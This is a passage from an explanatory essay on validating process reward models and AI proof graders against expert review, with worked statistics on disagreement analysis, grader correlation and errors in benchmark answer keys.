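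$$\text{PRM} = \frac{k+130}{5000} \qquad\qquad \text{annotators} = \frac{k+70}{5000}$$

and the difference is

$$\frac{130-70}{5000} = 1.2\%$$

The unknown $k$ cancels. If both were right on all 4,800, the PRM would be 98.6% accurate and the annotators 97.4%. If both were right on only 4,300, the figures would be 88.6% and 87.4%. In either case the PRM is 1.2 percentage points more accurate, which the experts established by reading only 200 steps.

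Chance could explain some of the difference. If the disagreements are independent, the 95% range is about 0.65 to 1.75 points. The range would be wider if many of the disagreements came from the same few solutions, since one misunderstanding can affect several steps.

The programme should also look at the direction of the disagreements. The 200 cases might divide like this:

| Disagreement | Experts side with PRM | Experts side with annotators |
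|---|---|---|
| PRM accepts, annotators reject | 110 | 40 |
| PRM rejects, annotators accept | 20 | 30 |

Here the annotators wrongly rejected 110 valid steps, while the PRM wrongly rejected 30. But the PRM missed 40 invalid steps that the annotators caught, and the annotators missed only 20 that the PRM caught. The PRM is therefore more accurate overall but worse at catching invalid steps. A developer who used it for best-of-N selection or as a reward might end up with more bad reasoning than before, because both uses favour errors the PRM misses.

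Experts should not know which verdict came from the PRM, and they should decide beforehand how to treat easily fixed flaws. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who spent two days at Harvard in 2026 grading AI-written proofs. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

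If experts cannot settle every dispute, the programme can report a range for the PRM's advantage. If they side with the PRM in 110 disputes and with the annotators in 60, and leave 30 unresolved, the advantage is between 0.4 and 1.6 points, depending on who was right about the 30.

The programme should fix the PRM's cut-off on other data first, because choosing it on these same 5,000 steps would flatter the PRM.

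Experts who read only the disputed steps will miss the mistakes that the PRM and its annotators share, which are the ones to expect if the PRM has inherited the annotators' blind spots. To estimate how many there are, the programme has to add a random sample of the agreed steps. If experts find 6 errors in a sample of 300, there are probably about 96 among all 4,800 agreed steps. If they find none, there could still be nearly 50. Mixing the agreed steps with the disputed ones also keeps experts from assuming that every step is contentious.

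### High correlations and wrong verdicts

Many papers report the correlation between an automatic grader and human graders instead of reviewing the cases where they disagree. But a high correlation is weak evidence that any single verdict is correct. One example is ProofAutoGrader, which Google researchers described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* in November 2025. It is a model judge rather than a PRM trained on annotators' labels, but the same statistical problem affects both.

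ProofAutoGrader is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, a reference solution and marking guidelines. It graded 840 solutions from 14 models, which each attempted 60 olympiad-style problems. The models' average scores from ProofAutoGrader and from human experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, on 170 internal systems.

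Each average covers 30 problems, so mistakes on individual proofs largely cancel. Suppose a grader's errors on single proofs have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the 7-point scale, which would make it a poor guide to any one proof. If the errors are independent, their average over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of only 2.5/√30, or about 0.46 points. The human averages for the 14 models on the basic problems are much more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The expected correlation is then

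$$\frac{1.7}{\sqrt{1.7^2 + 0.46^2}} \approx 0.97$$

This grader would rank the models well while misjudging many of their proofs. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant bias. A grader that scored every proof one point higher than the humans did would still correlate perfectly with them. The researchers report that ProofAutoGrader tends to score proofs too high.

In a harder test in the same paper, models graded 1,000 individual proofs as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best model, o3, matched the human category 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%. Guessing would give about 25%. The models had no reference solutions or marking guidelines, so the results do not show how much of the drop comes from judging proofs one at a time.

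Most of ProofAutoGrader's own disagreements with the experts were between "incorrect" and "partly correct", and these change an average little. Others were large. One problem gives four positive numbers with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. A model correctly noted that x + y + z + t is also at least four times the fourth root of xyzt, and then concluded that

$$8\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \ge xyzt$$

The step does not follow, because knowing that both sides are at most 2(x + y + z + t) does not determine which is larger. With x = 81 and the other three numbers equal to 1, the left side is 24 and the right side is 81. ProofAutoGrader accepted the step, while the human grader gave the solution 0 out of 7.

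In a geometry problem, the disagreement went the other way. A model's solution differed from the reference and relied on a lemma that was false as written because it omitted a condition. With the condition added, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the solution worked. The human grader gave the solution 6 points, and ProofAutoGrader gave it 0. ProofAutoGrader correctly identified the lemma as false, so a step annotator might have rejected that line too. But its score gave the error too much weight. Experts reviewing such a dispute need to know whether they are judging the line or the whole argument.

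The researchers treated the human grades as correct throughout. They say that ProofAutoGrader may detect details that human graders miss, but without an independent review of the disagreements, they cannot say how often it was right. They recommend using it alongside human verification when individual grades have to be accurate.

### How reliable is the experts' answer key?

All these tests depend on somebody having the right answer, and experts can be wrong about their own problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and according to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, another mathematician reviewed each one without knowing who had written it.

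In January 2026, while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI still found faults in two of the hardest problems, as it explained in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. According to the changelog on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, one problem's grading program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, and the other problem's statement was faulty. Epoch AI also corrected a public sample problem after several models correctly answered the question as written, which was not the question its author had intended.

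On 11 May, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a much larger, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and said it would release corrected scores after a thorough human review. On 12 June it published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350. The error rate was no higher in the hardest tier, where 19 of 50 problems were affected.

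Models therefore played a large part in finding the errors, and people decided which flags to accept. The final share is higher than the share flagged in May, so the review must have found more errors after that announcement. Epoch AI's notices don't include how many flags people rejected or who found the additional errors, so nobody can calculate the models' false-alarm rate from them.

An earlier human check found fewer faults. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems, described in the benchmark's technical report, found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. At a rate of 42%, about 15 of the 35 would be faulty. The sample came from an early version, and the reviewers may have defined errors differently, but they probably missed some.

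Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". After the correction, every model scored higher, but their ranking barely changed. This resembles the pattern in ProofAutoGrader's averages. A faulty answer key can rank models well even when it marks many correct answers wrong.

The 42% counts faults in problem statements and grading programs as well as wrong answers, and writing an original research-level problem is harder than judging one line, so the figure is not the rate at which experts mislabel steps. It does show that review by a second expert may not be enough to make a test set reliable. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) checked whether each of the 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, the source of ProcessBench's hardest material, was solvable and had a verifiable answer. They set 247 aside as non-standard.

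A fairly small number of expert mistakes could change the conclusion of the disagreement review above. If 31 of the 130 verdicts in the PRM's favour were wrong, the annotators would have been right more often than the PRM. A programme should therefore have a second expert judge a sample of the disputes without seeing the first verdict.

If a model looks for mistakes in the answer key by solving each problem and comparing answers, it will miss any mistake it shares with the key's author. Correcting the key this way would gradually bring it closer to the models' answers, and a PRM built from a similar model would then look better than it is.

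### When to stop or narrow the labelling

A team should set its stopping rules before it sees the test results, because once it has hired annotators it will be inclined to find reasons to continue. The following signs are worth watching for at each level of difficulty.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| New labels no longer improve the PRM on steps with known answers | Stop buying labels of that kind |
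| The PRM agrees more with annotators but becomes less accurate | Remove the new labels and return to the earlier PRM |
| Specialists overturn most of the annotators' rejections | Train on a rejection only after someone confirms it |
| The PRM wins disputes about some kinds of step and loses others | Keep annotators only on the kinds where they win |
| Annotators mark a large share of steps "cannot judge" | Move those steps to specialists or formal checking |
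| Specialists cannot settle the disputes | Stop labelling at that level |

The programme can use the disagreement method to decide whether new labels still help. Suppose it adds 10,000 labels, retrains the PRM, and compares the old and new versions on 1,000 steps with known answers. They disagree on 60 steps, of which the new version gets 33 right and the old one 27, a gain of 0.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.5. This result does not justify another 10,000 labels, but it does not prove that the labels are useless. If a gain of one point would be worth the cost, the programme needs a larger test to decide.

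Narrowing what annotators check is often better than ending human annotation. Annotators who can no longer judge research-level arguments may still catch wrong calculations and misquoted theorems more reliably than the PRM does. They may also still be useful for judging steps from a new generator whose style the PRM has not seen.

When specialists cannot settle the disputes, more labels will not help, because nobody can tell whether they make the PRM better or worse. The programme can still check final conclusions against formal proofs or later evidence when they exist. For individual steps, it should rely on the PRM only up to the highest difficulty at which the PRM last passed a test.
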